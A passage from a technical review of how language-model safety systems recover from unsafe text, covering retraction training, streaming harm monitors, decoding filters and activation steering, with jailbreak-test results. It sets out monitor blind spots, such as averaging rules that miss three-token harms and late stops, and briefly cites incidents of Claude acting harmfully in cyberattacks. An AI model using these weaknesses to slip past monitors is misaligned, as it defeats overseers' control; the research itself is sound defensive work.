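After supervised training, the models wrote their own replies and a second language model judged them. On one set of harmful requests, ordinary versions of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models gave harmful replies 24% to 28% of the time. The new training reduced this to 1% to 2% and left scores on knowledge and maths tests almost unchanged. When the researchers blocked retractions in one of the trained models, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to 18%. Blocking retractions only in the middle of replies raised it to 7%. Most of the improvement therefore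 came from retracting harmful text rather than avoiding it in the first place.

The scoring rule may help explain this. A safe reply earned 1 point whether the model wrote it safely from the start or replaced a harmful passage along the way. A harmful reply lost 1 point, or only 0.2 if the model had made a justified retraction but the reply was still harmful afterwards. The model therefore has little reason to avoid a harmful passage that it expects to retract. This rule makes sense if the user never sees the retracted passage, but not if the text appears as the model writes it.

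### Recovering within the reasoning

Reasoning models have more room to recover because they write a long hidden draft before they answer. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three open models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a safety classifier checks the reasoning token by token. If it flags two tokens in a row, the program cuts the reasoning at the first and stores the text up to that point. Later training runs start from these stored fragments. The model earns a reward if its final answer to a harmful request is safe, or if it doesn't refuse a harmless one.

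Bad starts become rarer during training, so the program stores them to keep training the model to recover from them. It discards the oldest as new ones arrive, so the collection reflects the mistakes the model currently makes.

The table shows the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of requests written to get around safety training.

| Training | DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
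|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.1% | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70.5% | 87.8% | 82.8% |
| Recovery from a fixed set of bad starts | 74.9% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| Recovery from the model's own bad starts | 91.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

Training the models on their own mistakes helped both Qwen-based models considerably more than training on a fixed set of examples, but made little difference for the Llama-based one. Maths scores stayed about the same. Qwen3-8B answered 96.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 98.8%.

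Recovery was much weaker when the reasoning drifted towards harm gradually, with few obvious signs. On a set of such cases, the two DeepSeek models reached a safe answer only 23.5% and 37% of the time, though without the training they never did. The classifier that selects the training fragments may be partly responsible, because the model is trained only on mistakes that the classifier recognises.

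Some reasoning models can recover from unsafe reasoning without retraining. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a program that scores the reasoning as it develops and inserts "Wait, think safely" when the score falls too low. In one model that reads images and text, this cut the attack success rate from 63.3% to 5.7%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes training a model to assess safety before the reasoning begins, on the grounds that the reasoning itself weakens the model's safety.

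### Whether planted text is a fair test

Many of these experiments measure recovery from harmful text that the model did not write, and newer models can sometimes tell that the text is not theirs. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test that inserted text contradicting models' usual preferences into their replies. When prompted, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the inserted text as not its own in 9% to 35% of cases and raised no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual position without mentioning that anything was wrong.

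The test used choices between two options, not harmful requests, but it suggests a problem for safety tests that plant text in a model's reply. A model may abandon a planted passage because it conflicts with what the model would normally write. A harmful passage that the model wrote itself might be harder to abandon, in which case tests with planted text would overstate the model's ability to recover. The results of Sel and colleagues on ordinary harmful requests and those in the table for *Self-ReSET* avoid this problem because the models wrote the whole reply.

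### When recovery comes too late

With all these methods, the model has already produced some harmful text by the time it recovers. In the two-state chain, the methods mostly raise the recovery rate $r$, which does not help with irreversible harms. Whether this matters depends on who or what has received the text.

Harmful text that a model later corrects matters least if nobody has read it. A service can hide the model's reasoning, or hold back the whole reply until it is complete, and show only the corrected version. The harmful draft then just wastes some computing time. This works only if the service controls the software, since anyone running an open model can read the raw output, including any text before a reset.

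If users see the reply as the model writes it, they can see harmful text before the model corrects itself. With a check every 100 tokens, an average of about 50 harmful tokens would appear before the next check. Fifty tokens might be too few to explain a complicated procedure, but they are enough to reveal a password. A service can avoid this by delaying the display. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, holding back the latest 100 tokens delays the reply by two seconds. Sel and colleagues propose a small buffer of this kind, but it protects the user only if it is at least as long as the passage the model retracts.

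A model could also change course before it writes anything harmful. *SafeRI* (2026) trains vision-language models to do this. Each training example consists of the harmless start of an unsafe reply, cut just before the first clearly risky token, followed by a short transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. However, a separate component has to recognise the danger in time, and its warning can affect only the next token because the network has already calculated the current one.

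The objection is strongest for agents, whose commands can take effect immediately. Anthropic examined several cybersecurity incidents in which Claude had been told to carry out an attack and took harmful actions. In some cases, the model tried to stop the task. Stopping can prevent further damage, but it doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest inserting their marker just before an agent acts, so that the check happens while the command is still only text.

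## How a monitor judges a reply that is not finished

Several of the methods for recovering from a bad start need a way to recognise harm before the reply is complete. A streaming monitor is a classifier that scores a reply while the model is writing it, usually after every token, and stops the reply if the score gets too high. These monitors learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, unlike the factual-error detectors that look for signs of uncertainty.

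### A choice after every token

After each token, the monitor must either stop the reply or let it continue, without seeing the rest. Neither choice is easy to undo, because the user sees the next token if the reply continues, and nobody learns how it would have ended if it stops. The service therefore can't count false alarms by checking how the stopped replies would have ended.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for stopping a harmless reply and 99 for letting a harmful one finish. A monitor that could decide only once should stop whenever the risk $q_t$ is above 1%. But a monitor can also wait for another token, which does no damage if that token is harmless. The opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could have a risk of 50% and still be worth continuing, because it tells the user nothing useful and the next few words may show whether the reply will be harmful. Waiting is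 much more dangerous when those few words could do all the harm, as when they reveal a password. The best time to stop therefore depends on both $q_t$ and how much damage the next few tokens could do.

A cautious monitor can refuse many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that combined a classifier for prompts with a streaming classifier for replies. Set to favour catching harm, it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai. A later version covered only chemical weapons and was trained on many more examples of harmless text. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and still blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not in its training data.

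### The best a monitor could do

A monitor that knows $q_t$ exactly tracks a risk that, as shown earlier, stays the same on average after the next token. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected amount after the next bet equals the current amount.

Suppose this monitor stops a reply at the first token where the risk reaches a threshold $c$, and let $S$ be the share of replies it stops. Because the risk stays the same on average at every step, its average at the moment when a reply stops or ends is still $q_0$. The stopped replies have a risk of at least $c$ at that moment, and the others have a risk of at least zero. So $q_0 \ge cS$, which means

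$$S \le \frac{q_0}{c}$$

With $q_0 = 0.001$ and $c = 0.5$, the monitor stops at most 0.2% of replies. This limit is the same for replies of any length, even though a 10,000-token reply gives the monitor 10,000 opportunities to stop. The same inequality explains why the anytime-valid scores described earlier rarely reach a high value without real evidence.

At least a share $c$ of the stopped replies would have been harmful, so the harmless replies that the monitor stops make up at most $(1-c)\,q_0/c$ of all replies. The table gives both limits for $q_0 = 0.001$.

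| Threshold $c$ | Most replies it can stop | Most harmless replies it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 0.011% |

This monitor also flags every harmful reply eventually, because the risk of such a reply is 1 by the time it ends and so must reach the threshold at some point. But the flag may come too late. If nothing in the text indicates harm until the last sentence, the risk stays low until then, and even knowing $q_t$ exactly gives no earlier warning.

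In the example of the two openings, 1% of replies open by complying, and a perfect monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would stop them after one token, although one in ten would have turned out harmless. Another 0.1% of all replies open by refusing and turn harmful later. The monitor would stop these only once their risk rose above 0.5.

### How false alarms add up

A real monitor only estimates the risk, and its mistakes don't have to balance out in this way. Suppose that on harmless text it raises a false alarm with probability 0.0001 at each token, independently of the others. The chance that it wrongly stops a harmless reply of $T$ tokens is

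$$1-(1-0.0001)^T$$

which is 1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. This is LeCun's formula with false alarms in place of errors, and here there is no recovery, because one alarm ends the reply. To wrongly stop only one in a thousand replies of 1,000 tokens, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million tokens.

Monitors can achieve rates this low. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newer system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Replies averaged about 600 tokens in the sample that Sharma and colleagues used to estimate costs. If that average still holds, the newer system raised about one flag, justified or not, per 1.2 million tokens.

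A classifier built for complete replies does much worse on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to classify complete replies. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when run on the whole text, but wrongly stopped 36.8% when run after every token.

One remedy is to require several flagged tokens in a row. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical monitor that flags 1% of harmless tokens and 90% of harmful ones, each independently of the others.

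| Flags in a row needed to stop | Harmless 1,000-token replies stopped | Average number of harmful tokens before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.7 |

False alarms tend to cluster, which limits the benefit of waiting for three flags in a row before stopping a reply. If false alarms were independent, this rule would make a useless monitor good and add only two tokens of delay. But a passage about preventing overdoses, for example, may trigger false flags for a whole sentence. If the 1% of tokens flagged by mistake came in runs of 20, about 39% of the replies would contain a run, and the rule would prevent none of those stops.

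The streaming version of Qwen3Guard requires two flags in a row, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Li and colleagues instead stop a reply once the total number of flagged tokens reaches $k$, wherever those tokens are. As they raised $k$, the share of stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. False flags add up over a reply, so this rule is more likely to stop long replies wrongly. With an average of one false flag per 1,000 tokens and $k$ at 3, it would wrongly stop 8% of 1,000-token replies but nearly all 10,000-token ones.

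Another remedy is to average the scores, and Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on the average over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose the raw score is −4 on harmless text and 4 on harmful text, and the monitor stops the reply when the average reaches zero. A single false spike raises the average only to −3.5, but real harm has to continue for eight tokens before the monitor stops the reply. If the only harmful text is a three-token password, the average peaks at −2.5 and the monitor never stops the reply.

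Lenin and colleagues point out that a monitor can't catch a harmful answer of one or two tokens if its rule requires a long run of high-scoring tokens. Such rules still do well on public tests, because most harmful replies there are long. They designed HaloGuard 2.0, an open streaming monitor, to catch short harmful answers too. It stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70.

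### What a label means halfway through

A monitor that decides at every token must learn from labels that usually describe whole exchanges. Suppose two training replies begin with the same 40 harmless tokens, but one goes on to give a dangerous procedure and is labelled "harmful", while the other doesn't and is labelled "harmless". It isn't obvious what the monitor should learn about the 40 shared tokens.

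Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to predict the final label $y$ at every token. Apart from a term that keeps the network good at predicting text, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}(y, p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the monitor's score after $t$ tokens and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when the score is close to the label. For the 40 shared tokens, the score with the lowest total penalty is 0.5, because half of the replies that start this way are harmful. In general, this loss rewards the monitor for giving the share of training replies with the same prefix that end badly. That is $q_t$, but for the training data.

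A monitor's score can overstate the real risk because training data contain far more harm than ordinary traffic. Suppose half of the replies in training are harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in ordinary traffic, and nothing else differs. By Bayes' rule, a score of 0.5 then corresponds to a real risk of 0.001, and a score of 0.999 to a real risk of 0.5. A developer can correct for this by using realistic traffic to choose the threshold.

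The classifier's score also has to account for a stop being final. Sharma and colleagues therefore began training with the score at each token and gradually shifted to the highest score so far. With the highest score, a brief spike early in a harmless reply adds to the penalty at every later token, so the monitor learns to avoid such spikes. They didn't use the highest score from the start because only the highest-scoring token would then affect training, which can make training unstable.

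Cunningham and colleagues consider 0.5 the wrong answer for the shared opening, since the opening itself is harmless. They changed how much each token counts. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged raw score at token $t$, its weight in the loss is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$, the value they used, a token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The monitor can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful reply at almost no cost, provided it gives a high score later. In a harmless reply, a single confident mistake carries most of the weight. A monitor trained this way no longer estimates $q_t$. Its score is closer to a measure of harm that has already appeared, so the bound of $q_0/c$ doesn't apply to it.

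Cunningham and colleagues tested this method on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons, using a probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Removing either the weighting or the averaging raised this rate, and removing both raised it the most. But the test counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, so the true success rate may be higher.

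Probes of this kind also take very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that reading all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate four-billion-parameter classifier takes about eight billion. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe therefore checks every exchange and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

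### Labelling individual tokens

Other developers label individual tokens. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 replies, by asking a language model which sentences were harmful. They then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful, and words such as "of" as harmless. They had first tried asking a language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing word probabilities between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it, but neither gave sensible labels. Their final method is crude too, because it labels "water" as harmful whenever the word appears in a harmful sentence.

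Their monitor learns from these labels and from the label of the whole reply. An extra term in the loss penalises it for judging a complete reply harmful without finding any harmful token. The largest version caught 97.2% of harmful replies and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it needed 18% of a reply to reach a verdict, or about 75 words for a harmful reply of average length. These results come from replies in the same dataset, so they don't show how well the monitor would handle other kinds of harm.

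The Qwen3Guard Technical Report finds the token where harm starts by combining sampled continuations with a judge, as described earlier. Every token from that point on gets the label of the whole reply. On public tests, the streaming monitor scored about two F1 points lower than the version that reads complete replies. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed harm and false alarms.

For part of HaloGuard 2.0's training data, Lenin and colleagues built replies so that they knew exactly where the harm started. They generated a harmless opening and a harmful continuation separately, joined them, and labelled the tokens before the join safe and those after it unsafe. They gave tokens within 16 tokens of the join three times the normal weight so that the monitor would learn when to react. In the rest of the data, a language model quoted the first passage that made each reply unsafe,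 and the researchers left replies on which two judges disagreed out of the loss.

### Whether the monitor reads the reply

A monitor can do well on many tests by judging only the prompt. In FineHarm, 99% of the harmful replies answer a harmful prompt, but so do 37% of the harmless ones. A rule that stopped every reply to a harmful prompt would therefore catch 99% of the harmful replies and wrongly stop 37% of the harmless ones. The full-reply classifier that Li and colleagues ran after every token had almost the same results, at 98% and 37%. It could have picked up the topic from the first few words, though the results don't prove that it had learned such a rule. Their own monitor wrongly stopped so few harmless replies that it must have used more than the prompt.

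Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut using 332 matched pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A monitor handles a pair correctly if it stops only the harmful reply. The table shows the results for HaloGuard 2.0 after its first stage of training.

| Replies the monitor stopped | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
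| Only the harmful one | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The monitor gave both replies the same verdict in 86% of pairs. If its verdicts had been independent, it would have stopped only the safe reply in about 61 pairs, but it never did. Some agreement is natural, because the two replies share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The timing is stronger evidence, because when the monitor stopped a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began, so it can't have been reacting to the harm itself.

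This happened because 98% of the unsafe replies in the first stage of training data were harmful from their first token. With few examples of harmful replies that opened safely, training did little to teach the monitor to wait for evidence. Lenin and colleagues first tried relabelling about 19,000 borderline replies as safe. This halved the rate of false alarms, but the share of harmful text the monitor caught also fell by 17 percentage points, because it had started to treat whole topics as safe.

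Lenin and colleagues then generated about 106,000 more replies, pairing each safe reply with a harmful reply to the same prompt. In half of the harmful replies, the harm began partway through. In an early version of this data, different models had written the safe and harmful replies. The share of pairs that the monitor handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 score on public tests improved by only 0.16 points. The researchers think the monitor had partly learned another shortcut, which was to recognise each model's writing style. In the final data, the same model wrote both replies in a pair.

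The released monitor's parameters are the average of those from before and after this second stage. Its average F1 score on six public tests is 83.6, up from 72.8, and it raises 38% fewer false alarms. Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on the same tests, and they had used the monitor's errors on those tests to plan the new training data. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each test and scored the monitor on the other half, the average was still 83.3, but this check doesn't remove the influence of the training data.

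Averaging the parameters also made the monitor worse at detecting harm that starts partway through a reply. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged monitor detected 47.6% of such cases, while the second-stage version before averaging detected 72.6%. The second-stage version had a lower F1 score on public tests, 76.3 against 81.0 for the averaged monitor. Lenin and colleagues suggest that operators who care more about catching harm early might prefer it.

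Hiding the prompt from the monitor would remove the shortcut, but some replies make sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system that judged the prompt and the reply separately with one that read them together. People trying to break the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the first and two in 226,000 against the second. The second rate is about half the first, but with only two cases the difference could be due to chance. The second system also used a larger model to check replies.

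### Predicting what comes next

Many false alarms happen because a phrase looks dangerous until the rest of the sentence arrives. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses. After a flag, the paper's system starts a second check while the reply continues. A small language model predicts roughly what the rest of the reply will contain, reasons about the whole reply and gives its own verdict. The system stops the reply only if this verdict is also "unsafe".

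To train the second model, Wang and colleagues cut replies at random points and had GPT-4o summarise what might come next and assess whether the reply was safe. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each summary with the actual continuation, and discarded the poor matches.

Tests of the system used replies from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The table compares results with and without the second check. The middle column covers four sets of harmless requests that look sensitive, and the last covers four kinds of jailbreak.

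| Model and system | Harmless requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first check only | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o, both checks | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, first check only | 20.9% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, both checks | 9.4% | 6.4% |

The second check can only cancel a stop, so it was bound to reduce false alarms. More importantly, it let through almost no additional attacks.

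Predicting the rest of the reply is a substitute for estimating $q_t$ by sampling many continuations, and it takes less compute. But it produces only one possible continuation, and it uses a small separate model that may not predict accurately what the larger one would write. The second check also takes time, because its model can write up to 1,024 tokens before giving a verdict. If users can see the reply in the meantime, harmful text may reach them after the first flag. Wang and colleagues found that the total running time was close to that of the first check alone, but this doesn't show how much harmful text would appear before a confirmed stop.

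### How late the stop comes

A monitor can catch a harmful reply and still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues checked how often this happened in 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. Their two classifiers together blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When the streaming classifier had blocked a reply, the researchers cut it at the token that first crossed the threshold. A language model then compared the visible part with an answer from a model without safety training, and judged 117 of these partial replies harmful.

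That is 1.17% of all attempts, including those that the prompt classifier blocked before the model wrote anything, so the share must be higher among the replies that the streaming classifier stopped. If the prompt classifier blocked 5,000 attempts, for example, the share would be about 2.5%. Another 330 attempts got past both classifiers. If all of those produced harmful replies, late stops increased the number of failures by about a third.

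A software error in the same project showed how much a short delay in stopping a reply can matter. Sharma and colleagues had offered rewards to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions, and one participant seemed to have found a method that worked on all of them. The error had let up to 128 more tokens, or about 100 words, through after the classifier flagged a reply, which was enough to make a working monitor look as if it had failed.

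The Qwen3Guard Technical Report measures how promptly its monitor flags an unsafe reply, using human judgement as the reference. People disagreed about the exact token at which a reply became unsafe, so annotators marked the first unsafe sentence. In 813 replies where they agreed, the monitor's first flag fell in that sentence 86% of the time. The task was harder when the text included a model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. In 569 such cases, the monitor detected the harm within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Both figures leave out the cases where annotators disagreed, which were probably more difficult.

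A service can hide some of this delay by holding back the latest part of the reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test with a 40-token buffer. When the monitor flagged the text, the system discarded the buffer and had the model try again, up to five times. With reasoning switched off, the share of replies that a language model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

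## Where in generation to intervene

A monitor that detects a rising risk can stop the reply. A system can also refuse the prompt, change the probabilities of the next tokens, alter the model's internal state, or discard a finished reply and pick another. Each option applies at a particular point in generation, which determines how much information is available and how much of the reply can still be changed.

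| Place | What the system knows | What it can still change | Cost in delay and computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The request, but nothing about this particular reply | Everything | One check before the reply starts |
| The first tokens | How the reply opens | Almost everything | Extra work for a few tokens |
| Every token | All the text so far | Everything not yet written | Little with a probe, but much more if the system scores several candidates for each token |
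| Periodic checkpoints | All the text up to the checkpoint | The rest of the reply, and any text the service has held back | One check every 100 tokens, for example, with up to 100 tokens of harm between checks |
| The finished reply | The whole reply | Everything, if the user hasn't seen it | The user waits for the full reply, and each alternative costs as much as the original |
| Before an agent's action | The complete command and the work that led to it | Whether the command runs | One check per command, during which the agent waits |

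When users read a reply as the model writes it, a safety system that waits for more tokens has more evidence about the reply but can stop less of it from reaching the user. Waiting doesn't have this drawback if the text has no effect until the system releases it, as with a hidden draft or a command that hasn't run yet.

### The ideal change to each token

Suppose a system knows the exact risk of every prefix. It can then adjust the model's probabilities so that the model writes only safe replies and otherwise changes as little as possible. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate token $v$ on the condition that the finished reply is safe:

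$$P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t, \text{safe}) = \frac{P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)\,\big(1-q_{t+1}(v)\big)}{1-q_t}$$

The system multiplies each token's probability by the chance that a reply continuing with that token ends safely. It then divides by $1-q_t$ so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example of the two openings, this gives:

| Opening | Original probability | Chance of ending safely | Product | New probability |
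|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.00101 |
| Refusing | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.98901 | 0.99899 |

The probability of the complying opening falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The remainder is there because one in ten replies that open this way turns out to be harmless, and the rule keeps those. Adjusting only the first token would reduce the total risk from about 1% to 0.19%, while adjusting every token would reduce it to zero.

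This is because multiplying the adjustments along a whole reply cancels each numerator with the next denominator, leaving $(1-q_T)/(1-q_0)$. A harmful reply has a final risk $q_T$ of 1, so its probability becomes zero. Every safe reply becomes more likely by the same factor, here about 1.01. The result is the same as sampling complete replies until a safe one appears, except that the system never has to start again. No method that produces only safe replies stays closer to the original model, as measured by KL divergence.

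### Why blocking harmful words is not enough

A simpler system would block a token only when it makes the text harmful, then let the model choose another. But the complying opening contains nothing harmful, so this system would leave its probability at 1%, ten times the ideal.

Suppose one of those replies reaches "Next, mix the acid with", and names of dangerous ingredients have 98% of the next-token probability. Blocking those names leaves only the other 2%, which might include "care" or the start of a misspelled ingredient. The model then has to continue from a prefix it would rarely have written. The text may stop making sense, or it may give the same instruction in words the system doesn't recognise. The ideal rule would usually have avoided this sentence, because the risk was already high before the blocked word.

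Programs that force a model's output to follow a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language, have the same flaw. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) derives the same correction for them, which is to multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model will go on to satisfy the grammar. It approximates that chance with a small model whose input is the state of the parser, the program that checks the syntax. There is no parser for harmfulness, so a safety system has to estimate the corresponding chance from the text or the model's activations.

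### Estimating the risk of each candidate

Getting these estimates by sampling would take an enormous amount of computation. With 20 candidate tokens, 100 continuations for each and 300 tokens per continuation, the system would generate 600,000 tokens to choose one. Most methods therefore train a value function, a network that predicts from an unfinished reply how good the finished one will be. For safety, the value is $1-q_t$.

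Controlled decoding uses the value to shift the model's probabilities. In the version that Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, used as a comparison, the system multiplies each token's probability by

$$e^{\lambda(1-q_{t+1}(v))}$$

and renormalises. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the system favours safe tokens. In the two-openings example, $\lambda = 0.2$ lowers the complying opening only from 1% to 0.84%, while $\lambda = 10$ lowers it to about 0.0001%. No single setting reproduces Bayes' rule for every set of candidates.

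Einbinder and colleagues propose a filter instead. It removes every token whose chance of leading to a safe ending is below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. With $c$ at 0.5, the filter would remove the complying opening, along with the few harmless replies that start that way.

The advantage of a filter is that its interference has a limit. If the values are exact, the share of safe replies to a given prompt that the filter would disturb is at most

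$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}$$

For a prompt with a risk of 1%, the bound is about 1% of safe replies at $c = 0.5$ and 9% at $c = 0.9$. For a prompt with a risk of 50%, the bound at $c = 0.5$ is 100%, which is no guarantee. The proof uses the same martingale argument that limits a perfect monitor's false alarms. Because learned values are not exact, Einbinder and colleagues also describe a conformal method, like those covered earlier, for choosing the threshold from examples of safe replies.

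The system filters tokens with a small network trained to predict safety from the model's activations. At each step, it draws several candidate tokens and keeps the first that passes the filter, or the best-scoring one if none does. The table shows the share of replies that a language model judged harmless on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
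| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

These figures come from a robustness test and don't show each method at its best. Controlled decoding ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest of the five settings that Einbinder and colleagues tried elsewhere. The filter is meant to intervene selectively, but its thresholds allowed it to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies on the three sets. The same language model supplied the training labels and judged the results.

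The test added random noise to the value estimates. The filter produced more harmless replies than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. An error changes the filter's decision only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas any error changes the weights in controlled decoding. On HH-RLHF, noise twice as large as the normal variation in the estimates didn't reduce the filter's harmlessness, so it is unclear how much of the improvement there depended on accurate estimates.

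### How small errors distort a long reply

Errors in the value function can add up, as small differences between two models can. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, where a reply is acceptable only if it never contains c. The ideal system would write a and b equally often. If the value function is accurate except that it overrates a prefix by 10% whenever the latest token is a, the system chooses a about 52.4% of the time. The change at each token is small, but over 1,000 tokens the total variation distance from the ideal distribution reaches about 0.55. The replies still never contain c, but the error distorts other properties of the text, in this case the balance between a and b.

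A value function that reacts one token late gives every candidate token the same weight, because its estimate doesn't depend on the token under consideration. The model then generates text as if it had no guidance. A monitor that averages its scores over many tokens may therefore be nearly useless for choosing the next token, even if it reliably stops harmful replies.

A late estimate can still show that the previous token was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in an algorithm, VGB, which at each step either adds a token or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the value function. They prove that, for a broad class of errors in the value function, VGB avoids the loss of accuracy that otherwise grows with the length of the text. They tested it on tasks such as writing balanced brackets and Python test cases, not on harmful requests. A chatbot using VGB would have to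 hide its text until the erasing was finished, losing some of the speed of streaming.

### When to steer the model's internal state

Activation steering influences the choice of tokens indirectly, by changing the activations that produce them. Researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to some feature, such as toxic language, and add or subtract a multiple of it:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v$$

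Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is the direction, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $m_t$ is 1 if the system steers at that token and 0 otherwise. Many methods steer at every token, which tends to make the text less fluent.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., July 2026) tested whether steering a random selection of tokens would be enough. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Making the text more fearful or sad required steering 70% of tokens to keep over 75% of the effect.

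The experiment also tested steering a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the beginning. Steering random tokens at the same nominal rate had more effect, about twice as much for fear at a rate of 50%. This doesn't show that early tokens matter less, because the block method decided at random once per text whether to steer. At 50%, it left half of the texts unsteered. Even if the block worked as well as random steering whenever it was active, its average effect would be half as large. The paper also describes the block as part of the prompt, so the comparison may provide little evidence about the first words of a reply.

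*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, isolates the effect of timing better. The group kept the direction, strength and layer the same and varied only which tokens they steered. They calibrated every method to steer the same share of tokens, and the actual shares stayed within four percentage points of the target. One of their two new methods steers the tokens whose activations are furthest from the desired behaviour. The other also takes the last few tokens into account, so it steers more often when the text has been drifting away from that behaviour.

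When the methods could steer only a small share of tokens, the two new ones had two to three times the effect of steering at random points or where the model was most uncertain. The table shows how steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity affected its ordinary replies. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. The last column shows how often GPT-5-mini chose the steered reply over the unsteered one.

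| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Most uncertain half | 28.1 | 54.0% |
| Half furthest from the target behaviour | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half chosen using recent tokens as well | 23.9 | 56.2% |

In a separate test of Gemma on toxic prompts, again with half of the tokens steered, steering at random with a constant probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. Deciding when to steer based on the current token lowered it by 0.21, and using the recent tokens as well lowered it by 0.24. Random steering was therefore about half as effective as the best method on Gemma, even at a rate that had kept almost the full effect on Llama.

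Neither study compares early steering with late steering directly, and neither measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. Toxicity and emotion can appear in any sentence, so a system has many chances to correct them, but a decision to refuse may depend on one critical window.

### Evidence that earlier steering works better

Step-by-step reasoning is more like a refusal in this respect, because a model tends to begin it at the start of its response or not at all. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told models to answer directly without explanation and steered only the first step of generation. Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when the prompt asked for reasoning. In one example, the most likely first tokens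 were numbers and a dollar sign before steering, and the most likely afterwards was "Let", which often begins an explanation.

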